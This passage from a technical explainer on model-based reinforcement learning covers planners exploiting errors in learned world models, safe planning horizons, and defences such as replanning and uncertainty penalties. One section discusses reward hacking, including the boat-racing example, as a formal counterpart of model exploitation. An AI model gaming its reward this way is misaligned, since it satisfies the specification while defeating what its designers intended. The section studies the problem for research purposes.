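where M is the largest possible reward and d_t measures how far the predicted distribution of states at step t is from the true one, from 0 if they are identical to 2 if they have nothing in common. Take M = 1 and γ = 0.99, so that no return can exceed 100, and let the model go wrong 1% of the time. If it is back on track a step later, d_t stays at about 0.02 and the limit is about 2. If it never recovers, d_t climbs towards 2 and the limit is above 99, which guarantees almost nothing.

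A planner makes matters worse, because it favours paths where the accumulated errors happen to add reward.

### When the model and the world rank policies differently

The phrase "model exploitation" became established after a 2018 paper on world models by Ha and Schmidhuber and a 2019 paper by Janner and colleagues, although researchers had described the problem in similar words since the 1990s. This history comes from Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, who also give the term an exact definition. A model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

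J_world(π) > J_world(π′) and J_model(π′) > J_model(π),

where J is a policy's expected return. The two delivery routes are such a pair when the model puts p at 0.20 and the truth is 0.30. The world ranks the long route higher, by 3 to 1.5, and the model ranks the short one higher, by 4 to 3.

The definition concerns how the model ranks options, not how large its errors are. If the model put p at 0 when the truth was 0.23, it would overrate the short route by 5.75 and still rank the two routes correctly. Tiny errors can also reverse an important ranking. In one of Bhamidipaty and colleagues' constructions, an agent earns 1 per step for as long as it stays in a good state. One action keeps it there for certain, while the other has a small chance of dropping it into a state that earns nothing forever. Suppose that chance is 1% and the model swaps the two actions. None of its probabilities is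 off by more than 0.01, but with γ = 0.99 the agent picks a policy worth about 50 when the other is worth 100. With γ = 0.9, the same mistake leaves it with 9.2 out of 10. Bhamidipaty and colleagues use such cases to derive a formula for how far ahead an agent can safely look.

### Why some disagreement is almost unavoidable

Their main theorem applies when the agent's available policies include at least one policy together with every small adjustment of its action probabilities. Any two world models then rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, unless the models rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. If one of the two models is the real world, it follows that, with the same-return exception, an imperfect model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly.

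Suppose the delivery agent has a third route, certain to return 3.1, and that the true p is 0.23.

| Choice | Model's prediction | True expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Always short | 4 | 3.25 |
| Always third | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Always long | 3 | 3 |
| Short 20% of the time, otherwise long | 3.2 | 3.05 |

The model ranks the three routes correctly, but it ranks the mixture in the last row above the third route, when the mixture actually belongs below it.

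The general proof treats policies as points on a map, with expected return as the height of the ground. Heights differ between the model and the world, which gives two landscapes over the same map. At each point in a landscape, the gradient is an arrow in the direction where the ground rises fastest. If the two gradients at some point don't line up, some direction leads uphill in one landscape and downhill in the other. Small steps in that direction and in the opposite one lead to two policies whose ranking by expected return in the model is the reverse of their ranking in the world.

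In the example, the agent could use the third route 5 percentage points less often, the short route 1 point more and the long route 4 points more. The model predicts that this change would gain 0.005, but it would actually lose 0.0025.

In the remaining case, the arrows point the same way throughout a region. Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that the model and the world must then agree on every policy, including those outside the region. This harder half of the proof relies on expected return being a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's action probabilities, so agreement in a small region extends to all policies.

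The theorem also holds for the set of policies within any chosen margin of the best and for the set of policies that are almost deterministic, so the disagreements are not limited to absurd policies.

It doesn't show that a disagreement is large. The mixture and the third route differ by 0.1 in the model and by 0.05 in the world. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured gaps in a three-state environment with γ = 0.9, where returns can't exceed 10. The largest gap on which the two models disagreed was 0.66 for one exploitable pair and 4.35 for another. The second pair had more similar transition probabilities, so the size of a model's errors is a poor guide to how much they matter.

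The theorem also doesn't show that a planner will find the disagreement. A planner carries out only the policy that the model ranks highest. In the example this is the short route, which is also the best one in the actual environment, so the agent loses nothing. The proof covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and it gives little indication of how often a real planner will go wrong, which has to be measured in experiments.

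### The same problem with rewards

Reward hacking has the same formal definition, with two reward functions in place of two world models. Skalse and colleagues proposed it in 2022, along with a theorem that is a special case of the one by Bhamidipaty and colleagues. The boat in the racing game was hacking its reward, since it did hit the targets but the designer wanted something else. A robot that exploits its model has the right reward but plans around events that won't happen. In principle, model exploitation is easier to detect because the agent receives less reward than it predicted, while an agent that hacks its reward can receive exactly what it predicted.

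Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that any case of model exploitation can be restated as reward hacking, but not the reverse. For example, if reward depends only on which button the agent presses, a designer can reward the wrong button, but no error in the agent's model of what happens next can change how it ranks the buttons.

Imperfect rewards and imperfect world models also differ when the agent chooses from a finite list of policies. Outside a degenerate case, there is always some imperfect reward that never reverses the true ranking. It might, for instance, treat two policies as equal when one is better. The same conditions don't guarantee that such an imperfect world model exists. The counterexample is mild, though, because every possible model ranks its three policies in the same order.

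Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, gave a planner the true simulator, so that only its learned reward could be wrong. More search for a simulated running robot raised the true return from 884 to 980 when the planner used the true reward, but lowered it from 480 to 262 when the planner used a reward learned from crowd workers' comparisons of clips.

A second task was to open a drawer, using a reward learned from one experimenter's 300 comparisons of clips. When the experimenter preferred one clip to another, that preference matched the true ranking about 98% of the time. The robot arm opened the drawer in all 20 runs with the gentlest search, but in none with hard search. Accuracy on ordinary clips did not prevent this failure, because the planner's search led to behaviour unlike that in the clips.

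### When a longer search makes the plan worse

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) looked for the same effect in published world models that predict a compressed version of the next camera image. The planner used the cross-entropy method, with 300 sequences per round, to search for 25 actions whose predicted final image was closest to a goal image. After every round, the researchers ran the current plan in the simulator from the beginning, without replanning.

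In one task, an agent had to pass through a door between two rooms. Across 148 problems, success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60, while the predicted distance to the goal kept shrinking. The plan after 30 rounds failed on 52% of the problems that some earlier plan had solved. On all 61 problems where the two could be compared directly, the model scored the failing plan as better than the earlier successful one.

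Part of the cause was that some position labels in the published training set did not match the images, and the failing plans exploited the mismatch. Success reached 82% with a model that Tian and colleagues fine-tuned on corrected labels.

Some failing plans also used larger actions than any in the training data. Limiting actions to the range in the data raised success from 39% to 52%. But in a task where a robot arm moves a cube, only 3% of the actions were outside that range. The planner went on to lose 16% of the solved problems with or without the limit. The failing plans in this task consist of ordinary actions in sequences whose results the model mispredicts.

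The effect is common but not universal. Tian and colleagues tested thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8% of them, and in two of those six it failed on none. *Dream-MPC* (2026) also reports only small differences between predicted and actual returns on a task that involves swinging a two-link pendulum upright, and suggests that a short horizon and constant replanning helped.

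A gap between predicted and actual return can have causes other than exploitation. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), planners with quite different search methods all overestimated their return by 2.05 to 2.19 at a horizon of 10 steps. The value estimation method was optimistic by design, which would explain most of the gap.

### Grasps that succeed only in the model

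The cube task also shows what an exploited error can look like. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, the learned planner practised entirely inside a fixed world model, LeWorldModel. The paper reports failures in which the arm closed its gripper beside the cube, but the model predicted that the cube would attach to the arm anyway. The model was trained on expert demonstrations, which probably contained few missed grasps. A better search can't fix this error, because the planner is already finding what the model scores highest.

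The experimenters therefore ran the planner in the simulator, collected 3,600 episodes, mixed them in equal parts with the original data, and retrained the model, then the planner. An arm that does nothing already succeeds 56% of the time because many of the tasks need little or no movement. The last two columns show how much of the remaining 44 percentage points the planner gained.

| World model | Success before | Success after | Share of possible gain before | Share of possible gain after |
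|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 92.7% | 95.0% | 83.4% | 88.6% |
| PLDM | 85.3% | 93.3% | 66.6% | 84.8% |

The false grasps became much rarer in LeWorldModel after one round of this treatment, and a second round brought no further improvement. PLDM, a second world model, needed two rounds. Some of the gain may come from extra training. Still, the result fits the explanation that the planner had found a gap in the data, since the new episodes recorded what happens when the planner's own plans go wrong.

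### Which errors matter

If only some errors change the plan, a model's total prediction error may be a poor guide to how well an agent will plan with it. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, tested this in an 8-by-8 grid where an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state, including six that matter to the task, such as the positions of the agent and the key, and six that don't, such as a colour and the position of a drifting object. Wang and colleagues added noise to the true rules so that they could choose which numbers a model would get wrong.

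Two of the models had almost the same total error, 0.151 and 0.152. The first model's errors were all in the irrelevant numbers, and the agent using it reached the goal 97% of the time, as often as with a perfect model. The second model's errors were mostly in the relevant numbers, and the agent using it reached the goal 37% of the time. Across 48 such models, success had a rank correlation of −0.32 with total error and −0.98 with error in the relevant numbers alone.

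Even relevant errors did no harm while they were small, because the planner rounded each predicted position to the nearest cell. It tolerated less error when it looked further ahead, because the errors added up over the simulated steps until they moved the predicted position into another cell.

Whether a detail is relevant depends on the task. In a second version of the task, the colour showed which of two goals was safe, and reaching the other goal ended the episode with a penalty. Noise in the model's colour had been harmless in the first version, but here the agent succeeded 82% of the time instead of 97%, and it walked into the unsafe goal in 35 of 240 episodes.

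Results in practice are likely to be less clean than these, because here the experimenters chose the errors. When Wang and colleagues trained seven models from data, neither total error nor relevant error ranked them reliably. The correlation was +0.43 for both measures, which is the wrong sign. Planning with the model that had the lowest relevant error succeeded only 4% of the time. Wang and colleagues had trained that model to ignore the irrelevant numbers, and its longer predictions drifted away from anything in its training data, much as in Talvitie's video game.

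Another model learned from 12,000 random moves, in which the agent hardly ever picked up the key. Its average errors were small, but it never learned that picking up the key means carrying it. After a pickup, it predicted a value of 0.19 for "carrying", and the door opened only above 0.5. The model therefore predicted that every plan through the door would fail, and the agent never reached the goal. This is the pessimistic kind of error, where the agent misses a good plan rather than choosing a bad one.

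### Accurate predictions and poor plans

Researchers had pointed out by 2010 that the most accurate model isn't always the best one for planning. Singh (2026) gives a recent example in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, which tries to reproduce LeWorldModel's results in an arena with two rooms and a door. Singh compared the published model with two retrained versions, an early one with mistakes in its data processing and a corrected one, and tested each on the same 50 problems at each distance. In the table, an error of 1 means the model predicts no better than assuming nothing moves. The last column is the average distance from the far goal after 50 steps, in an arena about 192 units across.

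| Model | One-step error | Near goal, 50 steps | Far goal, 50 steps | Far goal, 150 steps | Final distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% | 40.5 |
| Published model | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% | 122.5 |
| Corrected version | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% | 116.6 |
| Random actions | – | 18% | 0% | 2% | 111.1 |

For near goals, recorded 25 frames after the start, the agent planned better with more accurate models. For far goals, recorded 100 frames after the start, it did best by a wide margin with the least accurate model. With the two more accurate models, it finished farther from the goal on average than an agent moving at random, though it still reached the goal more often. It tended to travel too far. Choosing the model with the lowest one-step error would have given the second best of the three for far goals, not the worst as Singh writes, but that model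 was 34 points behind the best at 50 steps.

This doesn't show that accuracy itself was the problem. The two accurate models predicted from the last three frames and the early version from only one, which could explain the difference. Singh also trained each version only once. One possible explanation is that a more accurate model makes large movements look more clearly worthwhile, but Singh did not test this.

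The way the planner scores its plans may also be to blame. Each plan covers only 25 actions, which is usually too few to reach a distant goal, so the planner favors plans whose end state is closest to the goal in the model's internal representation. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* proves that two models with perfect predictions can rank two goals in opposite order by this distance. In that paper's tests in the same arena, with goals 100 steps away, the cross-entropy method with LeWorldModel succeeded 13% of the time when it scored plans by this distance and 73% when it used a learned estimate of the number of steps remaining. With PLDM, the same change lowered success from 52% to 49%.

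## Should an agent look less far ahead when its model is poor?

A model's errors add up along a path, so an agent with a poor model may do better by looking less far ahead, even if its designer cares just as much about later rewards. Suppose an agent chooses between two doors. The left door earns 10 at once and the right door earns nothing. Either door then leads, with equal probability, to a good room that earns 1 per step forever or a bad room that earns nothing. With γ = 0.99, the left door is worth 10 + 99 × 0.5 = 59.5 and the right door 49.5.

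The agent has to estimate these chances from five tries of each door. If the right door led to the good room three times and the left door twice, the agent values the right door at 99 × 0.6 = 59.4 and the left at 10 + 99 × 0.4 = 49.6, so it picks the wrong one. It makes this mistake whenever the right door has led to the good room more often than the left, which happens 38% of the time. If the agent plans with γ = 0.9 instead, the rooms can add at most 9 to the value of either door. This is less than the 10 it gets for choosing the left door, so it always chooses correctly.

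The shorter horizon works here because the choice of door has no effect on what comes later. If the right door led to the good room 80% of the time and the left door 20%, the right door would be worth 79.2 and the left 29.8. An agent planning with γ = 0.9 would still go left, however many trials it had seen, and lose 49.4. A shorter horizon also helps less as the agent gathers more data. After 100 trials of each door in the original problem, an agent planning with γ = 0.99 picks the wrong one only about 7% of the time.

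### Why a long horizon leads to overfitting

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, by Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), separates the discount factor γ that an agent plans with from the one its designer judges it by. They show that when the model comes from limited data, planning with a lower γ can give better results by the designer's standard. They attribute this to overfitting, which happens when a learning program has so many rules to choose from that it finds one that matches accidents in its data. A planner similarly chooses among policies, and lowering γ limits how many of them could turn out best.

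The count includes every policy that is best under at least one possible set of transition probabilities, with the rewards held fixed. With γ = 0, it includes only the policy that takes the highest immediate reward in each state (assuming no ties). Raising γ can add policies but never removes one. When γ is close enough to 1, the count is at least |A|^(|S|−2), where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. With 10 states and 2 actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

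The proof that raising γ removes no policy from the list uses a slowed-down world. Suppose a policy is best in some world at γ = 0.9. In the slowed-down version of that world, at each step the agent stays where it is with probability 10/11 and otherwise moves as before. With γ = 0.99, every policy's return in the slow world is exactly ten times its return in the original at γ = 0.9, so the same policy is still best.

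Jiang and colleagues then limit how much the agent can lose compared with the best policy, judged by the true discount factor γ_true. Let rewards lie between 0 and R, and suppose the agent knows them and has seen n outcomes of every action in every state. With probability at least 1 − p,

loss ≤ R × [ 1/(1−γ_true) − 1/(1−γ) ] + [ 2R/(1−γ)² ] × √( ln(2|S||A|N/p) / (2n) ),

where N is the number of policies on the list for γ. The first term is the price of ignoring later rewards. It is the difference between the two effective horizons, and it falls to zero as γ rises to γ_true. The second term is the price of relying on the model. It grows with γ, both through 1/(1−γ)² and through N, and it shrinks as n grows.

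The total is usually lowest somewhere in between. With R = 1, γ_true = 0.99, 10 states, 2 actions, p = 0.05 and N at its maximum of 1,024, the limit is lowest at an effective horizon of 10 steps if the agent has seen each action about 11,000 times in each state. It is lowest at 20 steps if the agent has seen each about 44,000 times, so doubling the horizon takes four times the data. The formula shows why the best horizon grows with the data, but it is far too loose for choosing γ. In the 11,000-observation case, the limit is 95 even at its lowest point, and no policy can lose more than 100.

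A second version of the limit applies when the agent also estimates the rewards. It replaces N with a measure of how closely the policies' values can match random noise. This measure also grew with γ in 10,000 random problems, but Jiang and colleagues did not prove that it always does.

### Tests on random problems

To see whether the effect occurs in practice, they generated 1,000 random problems with 10 states and 2 actions. Each action could lead to any of five states, and the true γ was 0.99. The agent learned its model from 5, 10, 20 or 50 recorded paths of ten random actions, so it had seen each action in each state 2.5 to 25 times on average. It then planned with eleven values of γ from 0 to 0.99. They repeated this with 1,000 datasets for each problem and each number of paths.

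The loss fell at first as γ increased and the agent took more of the future into account, then rose as the agent overfitted. In a similar test, the return that the model predicted for the chosen policy kept rising with γ, even after the true return had begun to fall. The best γ increased with the amount of data, both on average and in almost every problem. Even with 50 paths, the best γ averaged below 0.65, which corresponds to an effective horizon of less than 3 steps, compared with a true horizon of 100 steps.

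These problems probably make short horizons look better than they are. Each action can send the agent at random to any of up to half of the states, so the effects of any one choice soon fade. An agent whose early choices can't be undone would lose more by ignoring the future.

The same pattern appears when the model is accurate but the search is limited. A limited set of simulations is in effect a rough model of the future, and it covers a smaller share of the possible paths as those paths get longer. Jiang and colleagues ran Monte Carlo tree search on RockSample, a standard test in which a robot looks for valuable rocks, with 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulated paths. They tried depths of up to 20 steps, and an intermediate depth always earned the most reward. The best depth increased with the number of simulations.

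### A horizon that limits the damage

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives a formula for how far ahead an agent can look before its model ranks two policies in seriously the wrong order. The formula uses two quantities:

- ε is the largest disagreement the designer will tolerate. A pair of policies counts only if the world prefers one by more than ε and the model prefers the other by more than ε.
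- δ is the model's largest error about a single step. For each state and action, it measures how much probability the model puts on the wrong next states. If the model gives a parcel a 20% chance of going missing and the true chance is 30%, the error for that step is 0.1.

For rewards between 0 and 1, the safe horizon is

H = [ (1+ε) + √( (1−ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2.

If the effective horizon is at most H, no pair of policies counts. With ε = 1, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ.

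| Largest one-step error δ | Safe horizon for ε = 1 | Corresponding γ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 steps | 0.76 |
| 0.01 | 11 steps | 0.91 |
| 0.0001 | 101 steps | 0.99 |

The agent needs a model with about a quarter of the error to look about twice as far ahead. Tolerating larger disagreements also lengthens the horizon. With δ = 0.01, raising ε from 1 to 5 extends it from 11 steps to 25.

The proof starts from a known limit on the error in any policy's predicted return, h − h/(1 + (h−1)δ), where h is the effective horizon. If one policy's return were more than ε above another's in the model but more than ε below it in the world, the prediction errors for the two policies would add up to more than 2ε, so at least one would exceed ε. Setting the limit equal to ε and solving for h gives H.

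No formula based only on ε and δ could allow a longer horizon. One example is the agent whose model swaps a safe action with one that has a 1% chance of ending all reward. At an effective horizon of 11 steps, the safe action is worth 11 and the risky one 10, so the model's value for each is off by exactly 1.

This is a worst-case guarantee, and typical disagreements may be far smaller. In the three-state environment, the two exploitable pairs of models had largest disagreements of 0.66 and 4.35, while the theorem's upper bounds were 8.79 and 8.52, respectively. For a third pair the bound was 5.58, although those two models ranked the tested policies identically.

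The guarantee also doesn't cover anything beyond the short horizon, because it uses the same γ to evaluate policies in the model and in the world. An agent with γ = 0 is perfectly safe in this sense, since it doesn't use its predictions about later states. Jiang and colleagues' first term accounts for the reward that such an agent would miss.

### When the agent sees only part of the state

An agent that can't tell its situations apart may have little use for a long horizon, even if its model is good. In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2025) generated 10,000 random problems with ten states each. They then merged the states into eight, six, four, two or one group, so that the agent couldn't tell apart states in the same group. For each version they computed the Blackwell discount factor, above which raising γ no longer changes the best policy.

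This factor tended to be lower when the agent could distinguish fewer groups. With a single group it was 0, because an agent that can't tell where it is can't respond to where its actions lead. The agents in this test reacted only to their latest observation, so an agent that remembers earlier ones could probably benefit from a longer horizon.

Lefebvre and Durand also derive a new limit on the loss from planning with a short horizon and an imperfect model. The part due to the short horizon is small if actions hardly affect which state comes next, or if the best and worst states differ little in value. In their example, a recommendation system loses nothing by planning one step at a time if today's recommendation has no effect on the outcomes of later ones.

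A separate experiment trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart. With accurate sensors, the highest γ tested, 0.98, worked best. With slightly noisy sensors, a lower γ could work better, and with very noisy sensors no agent learned the task. This is only indirect evidence about planning, because the agents had no world model to look ahead with.

### Horizon tests with learned models and forecasts

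*HaM-World* (2026) tests different horizons in a planner with a learned world model. The planner uses the cross-entropy method and normally looks 6 steps ahead. The experimenters changed only the horizon, without retraining the model.

| Task | Return at 6 steps | Best return (horizon) | Return at 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing a pole upright on a cart | 58.9 | 63.6 (12) | 61.7 |
| Make a two-legged robot run | 184.4 | 196.2 (14) | 168.1 |
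| Spin an object with a finger | 254.0 | 254.0 (6) | 36.0 |
| Reach a target with an arm | 150.6 | 150.6 (6) | 126.0 |

The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on every task. At 20 steps, the return was lower than at 6 on three of the four tasks, and each decision took three to five times as long.

Growing prediction error is probably not the only reason the return fell at longer horizons. Between 5 and 20 steps ahead, the model's error grew about eightfold on the finger task, where the return fell by 86%, and nearly sixfold on the pole task, where the return rose slightly. The planner also tried the same number of action sequences at every horizon, even though good sequences are harder to find when they are longer. The model had also learned from data that the planner collected while looking 6 steps ahead.

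Forecasts of electricity prices allow a cleaner test, because an experimenter can set their accuracy. de-Miguel-Rodriguez, Vargunin and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling*, simulated batteries that buy electricity when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive. The planner replanned every three hours with new forecasts, which were less accurate the further ahead they reached.

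The next table gives the most profitable horizon, in hours, for prices modelled on the Estonian day-ahead market. An error level of 1 roughly matches real day-ahead forecasts, and 10 roughly matches forecasts for the more volatile market that keeps the grid in balance.

| Time to empty a full battery | Error 0.1 | Error 1 | Error 3 | Error 6 | Error 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
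| 4 hours | 26 | 19 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| 8 hours | 28 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 24 hours | 28 | 15 | 9 | 8 | 6 |

The slower batteries need to look further ahead when forecasts are accurate, because they take longer to charge and discharge. Most of this difference disappears with poor forecasts. The pattern was similar across the nine price series in the study, with some exceptions.

The exact best horizon often matters little, because many of the revenue curves are nearly flat around their peak. A much shorter horizon often earned within a cent of the best one. In other cases the choice mattered more. For a 4-hour battery trading on a less variable price series, with forecasts about as accurate as real ones, looking too far ahead cut revenue by as much as 30%.

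Price series with less variation also had shorter best horizons. De-Miguel-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest this may be a side effect of their method. They added equally large errors to every series, and when prices differ little, such an error is more likely to make the cheaper of two hours look more expensive.

### What a short horizon gives up

Lowering γ causes a loss that better data can't remove. On Kaelbling and colleagues' three routes, an agent that plans with γ = 0.5 when the true γ is 0.95 gets less than a quarter of the best return, even with a perfect model. A horizon that suits a new agent with little data will therefore be too short later, unless the designer lengthens it as the model improves.

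The battery study also found that a horizon slightly too short can lose substantially more revenue than one slightly too long. With fast batteries and poor forecasts, the best horizon was only a few hours, and revenue fell steeply at horizons just below that.

A learned estimate of the value beyond the cut-off can recover part of the reward that a shortened simulation misses. The planner in *HaM-World* also uses such an estimate. The earlier the simulation stops, however, the more the estimate's errors affect the agent's choice of action.

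### Choosing the horizon

A designer can choose γ by cross-validation, a standard guard against overfitting. Jiang and colleagues split the recorded steps into three parts. They learned a model from two parts and computed the best policy in it for each candidate γ. They then scored each policy, using the true γ, in a second model learned from the remaining part. They repeated this with each part held out in turn and kept the γ with the highest average score.

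On 10,000 random problems, no fixed discount factor γ did best at every amount of data. A γ of 0.3 lost too much when data were plentiful, and 0.99 lost too much when they were scarce. Choosing γ by cross-validation did nearly as well as the best fixed value throughout.

However, the scores can be biased. The second model comes from even less data than the first and may understate how random the world is, which can favour short-sighted policies. Jiang and colleagues cite a result that this bias shrinks quickly as data grow, but add that real data sets are often fairly small.

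A single horizon also applies to every state, although a model may be accurate in some states and poor in others. The safe-horizon formula uses the largest error in any state. If a robot's model has an error of 0.0001 along a building's corridors and 0.01 at one door, the guarantee covers only 11 steps even in corridors far from the door, where the smaller error would allow 101.

In 2019, Xiao and colleagues proposed varying the horizon with the state. Their agent learned to estimate how much model error would build up over the steps after each state. It simulated further ahead where the estimate was low and switched sooner to a value learned without the model where the estimate was high. In their experiments, the agent learned more efficiently than the model-based and model-free methods they compared it with.

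Engineers have tried similar schemes in model predictive control. De-Miguel-Rodriguez and colleagues describe one by Bøhn and others, in which a controller learned through reinforcement learning how far to look ahead in each state, and performed better than it did with a fixed horizon. Lefebvre and Durand suggest varying the discount factor by state, because a few states can be enough to make the Blackwell discount factor very high.

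How well varying the horizon works depends on how accurately the agent can estimate its model's errors. The agent learns to estimate them from situations it has already encountered, so its estimates are likely to be least reliable in unfamiliar states, where a planner can find the plans whose reward the model overestimates most.

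## What makes such a planner harder to mislead?

Model errors do less damage when the planner looks less far ahead, shrinks its estimates towards a prior, or retrains the model on plans that failed. Most of the other defences change how the planner uses the model's predictions or improve those predictions, and one limits how hard the planner searches.

### Replanning after every action

When a planner replans after every action, small errors have little time to build up. Suppose a robot rolls 50 metres to a door and drifts 2 centimetres to the left with every metre, which its model doesn't account for. If it follows a fixed plan, it ends up a metre to the left of the door. If it checks its position and replans after every metre, it misses by only 2 centimetres, the error from the last metre.

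Replanning can't undo an irreversible first step. If the model wrongly predicts that a bridge will hold, the robot falls before it can replan. Replanning also doesn't change the model. If the model wrongly predicts that the robot can pass through a wall, the robot will push against the wall, see that it hasn't moved forward, and make the same plan again.

The close match between predicted and actual returns in *Dream-MPC* is weak evidence that replanning helps. The comparison covered three training runs on one task, with ten test episodes per run. It included no planner that followed fixed plans, so the match may just reflect an accurate model. *Dream-MPC* notes that models of other tasks may be less accurate.

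### Penalising uncertainty

A designer can train several models, called an ensemble, and lower the scores of plans for which their predictions differ. The models start from different random settings, so their predictions tend to differ more where data are scarce.

Suppose three models of the delivery job put the chance of losing a parcel on the short route at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. They predict returns of 6.5, 4 and 1.5 for that route, with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2.04. All three predict 3 for the long route. If the agent subtracts λ times the standard deviation from the mean, it switches to the long route once λ is above 0.49.

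Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, apply a penalty at every step. They replace the predicted reward r with

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where u estimates the model's error about the next state. The model misjudges a policy's return by the sum of its one-step errors, each measured by how much it misjudges the value of the next state. If λu is at least as large as each of these errors, the penalised return is never higher than the true return.

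This leads to a guarantee. For any policy π, let ε(π) be the discounted sum of u along the paths that the model predicts for it. Then

true(chosen) ≥ penalised(chosen) ≥ penalised(π) ≥ true(π) − 2λε(π).

The second step holds because the agent chooses the policy with the highest penalised return. The last step holds because the model may underestimate π's return by up to λε(π), and the penalty subtracts another λε(π). The agent therefore does almost as well as any policy whose results the model predicts reliably, such as the one that produced the data.

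The λ in the proof makes the penalty large even for small model errors. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, λ is 99. If the model puts 1% of its probability on the wrong next states, u is 0.02 (on a scale from 0 to 2) and the penalty is 1.98, more than the largest possible reward. Yu and colleagues therefore tune λ instead. For u, they use the largest standard deviation that any model in the ensemble predicts, though they acknowledge that this choice has no theoretical guarantee.

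In tests on recorded data from simulated robots, the method MBPO scored higher with the penalty than without it on 11 of 12 datasets. In another test, a four-legged robot had to run at an angle of 30 degrees, although the data showed it running straight ahead. It earned a reward of 2,531 with the penalty and 14 without it. The best path in the data earned 2,312.

MOReL, a method from the same year, instead ends the imagined path with a very large loss when the models disagree too much. MOPO's softer penalty lets an agent take a few uncertain steps and return to familiar states. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts this penalty for real robots.

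The main drawback is that the agent may avoid good plans because they are unfamiliar. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of the penalty in an agent with 100 models. In the table, random actions would score about 0 and an expert about 100.

| Penalty strength λ | Walking and running (12 datasets) | The same robots, less varied data (9 datasets) | Ant robot in a maze (4 datasets) |
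|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 | 43.2 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 | 12.0 |

On average, a penalty helped little and a strong one did harm, but the effect varied widely. On one dataset for a hopping robot, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8.

A simpler experiment shows how the harm arises. An agent chose between two slot machines 100 times, with data only on the first, which paid out half the time. The models disagreed roughly ten times as much about the second machine as about the first. With a strong enough penalty, the agent never tried the second machine, however often it paid out. Without a penalty, the agent tried it briefly and then kept to the better one. It lost a little reward this way when the second machine was worse and gained much more when it was better.

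*Dream-MPC* reports that a penalty based on disagreement between value estimates lowered the average return of an existing planner, TD-MPC2, from 761 to 166 on eight simulated humanoid tasks. Nearly all of the drop came from one reaching task, where the return fell from 5,037 to 399.

Choosing λ is difficult partly because the typical size of the disagreement depends on the task, as *UNIQ* (2026) points out. A λ that suits one task may be far too large for another.

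### How models can agree and all be wrong

The models in an ensemble usually learn from the same data, so they can have the same gaps. If all three delivery models learned from dry months, they might all predict a 0.2 chance of loss in the rainy season, when the true chance is 0.4. Because they agree, the penalty would be zero, and the agent would take the short route, whose true return is −1.

More data doesn't always make a planner harder to mislead. *Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, Shao and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes errors caused by scarce data from those caused by a model that is too simple for its environment. With enough data, an ensemble of models that are too simple can converge on the same best fit, which is still wrong.

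In one example, an agent walks ten steps down a hallway to a prize, losing 1 unit of reward per step. If it arrives when a status light reaches full brightness, it wins and two prize lights come on. The status light's next setting depends on its last two settings, but the agent's model uses only the current one. A model that predicts averages therefore predicts each prize light at a third of full brightness, which never occurs. The agent's value table treats that brightness as "off", so the agent never expects to win and never learns to walk to the prize, although a model-free agent does.

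A model that predicts probabilities gives each light an independent chance of 1/3, so it puts the chance of winning at 1/9. With ten prize lights instead of two, that chance falls to 1 in 59,049. The variance of the predicted returns also falls, so the model looks more certain although it is just as wrong.

Talvitie and colleagues instead measure the range between the highest and lowest returns the model considers possible, and have the agent rely less on the model when the range is wide. An unlikely win widens the range as much as a likely one. In their experiments, agents that computed the range this way could use flawed models safely. But the method can help only if the model treats the true outcome as possible. The delivery models from the dry months would still mislead the agent if they all ruled out flooding.

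### Planning for the worst plausible model

Instead of subtracting a penalty, an agent can keep a set of models that fit the data and choose the policy whose lowest predicted return is highest:

max over π of min over m of J_m(π),

where J_m(π) is the expected return of policy π in model m. With the original three delivery models, the short route's lowest prediction is 1.5, so the agent takes the long route for 3. Compared with taking the short route, this gains 1.5 if the chance of loss is 0.3, but gives up 1 if it is 0.2 and 3.5 if it is 0.1. Within each model, the agent still averages over chance. It considers a 30% risk of losing the parcel, not a certain loss.

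If the set includes the true model, the chosen policy's expected return is at least as high as the lowest return that any model in the set predicts for it. A set that is too small may leave out the true model, as with the three models from dry months, while one that is too large may include a model in which every useful plan ends badly. In the slot machine example, the agent never tries the second machine if one plausible model predicts that it never pays out.

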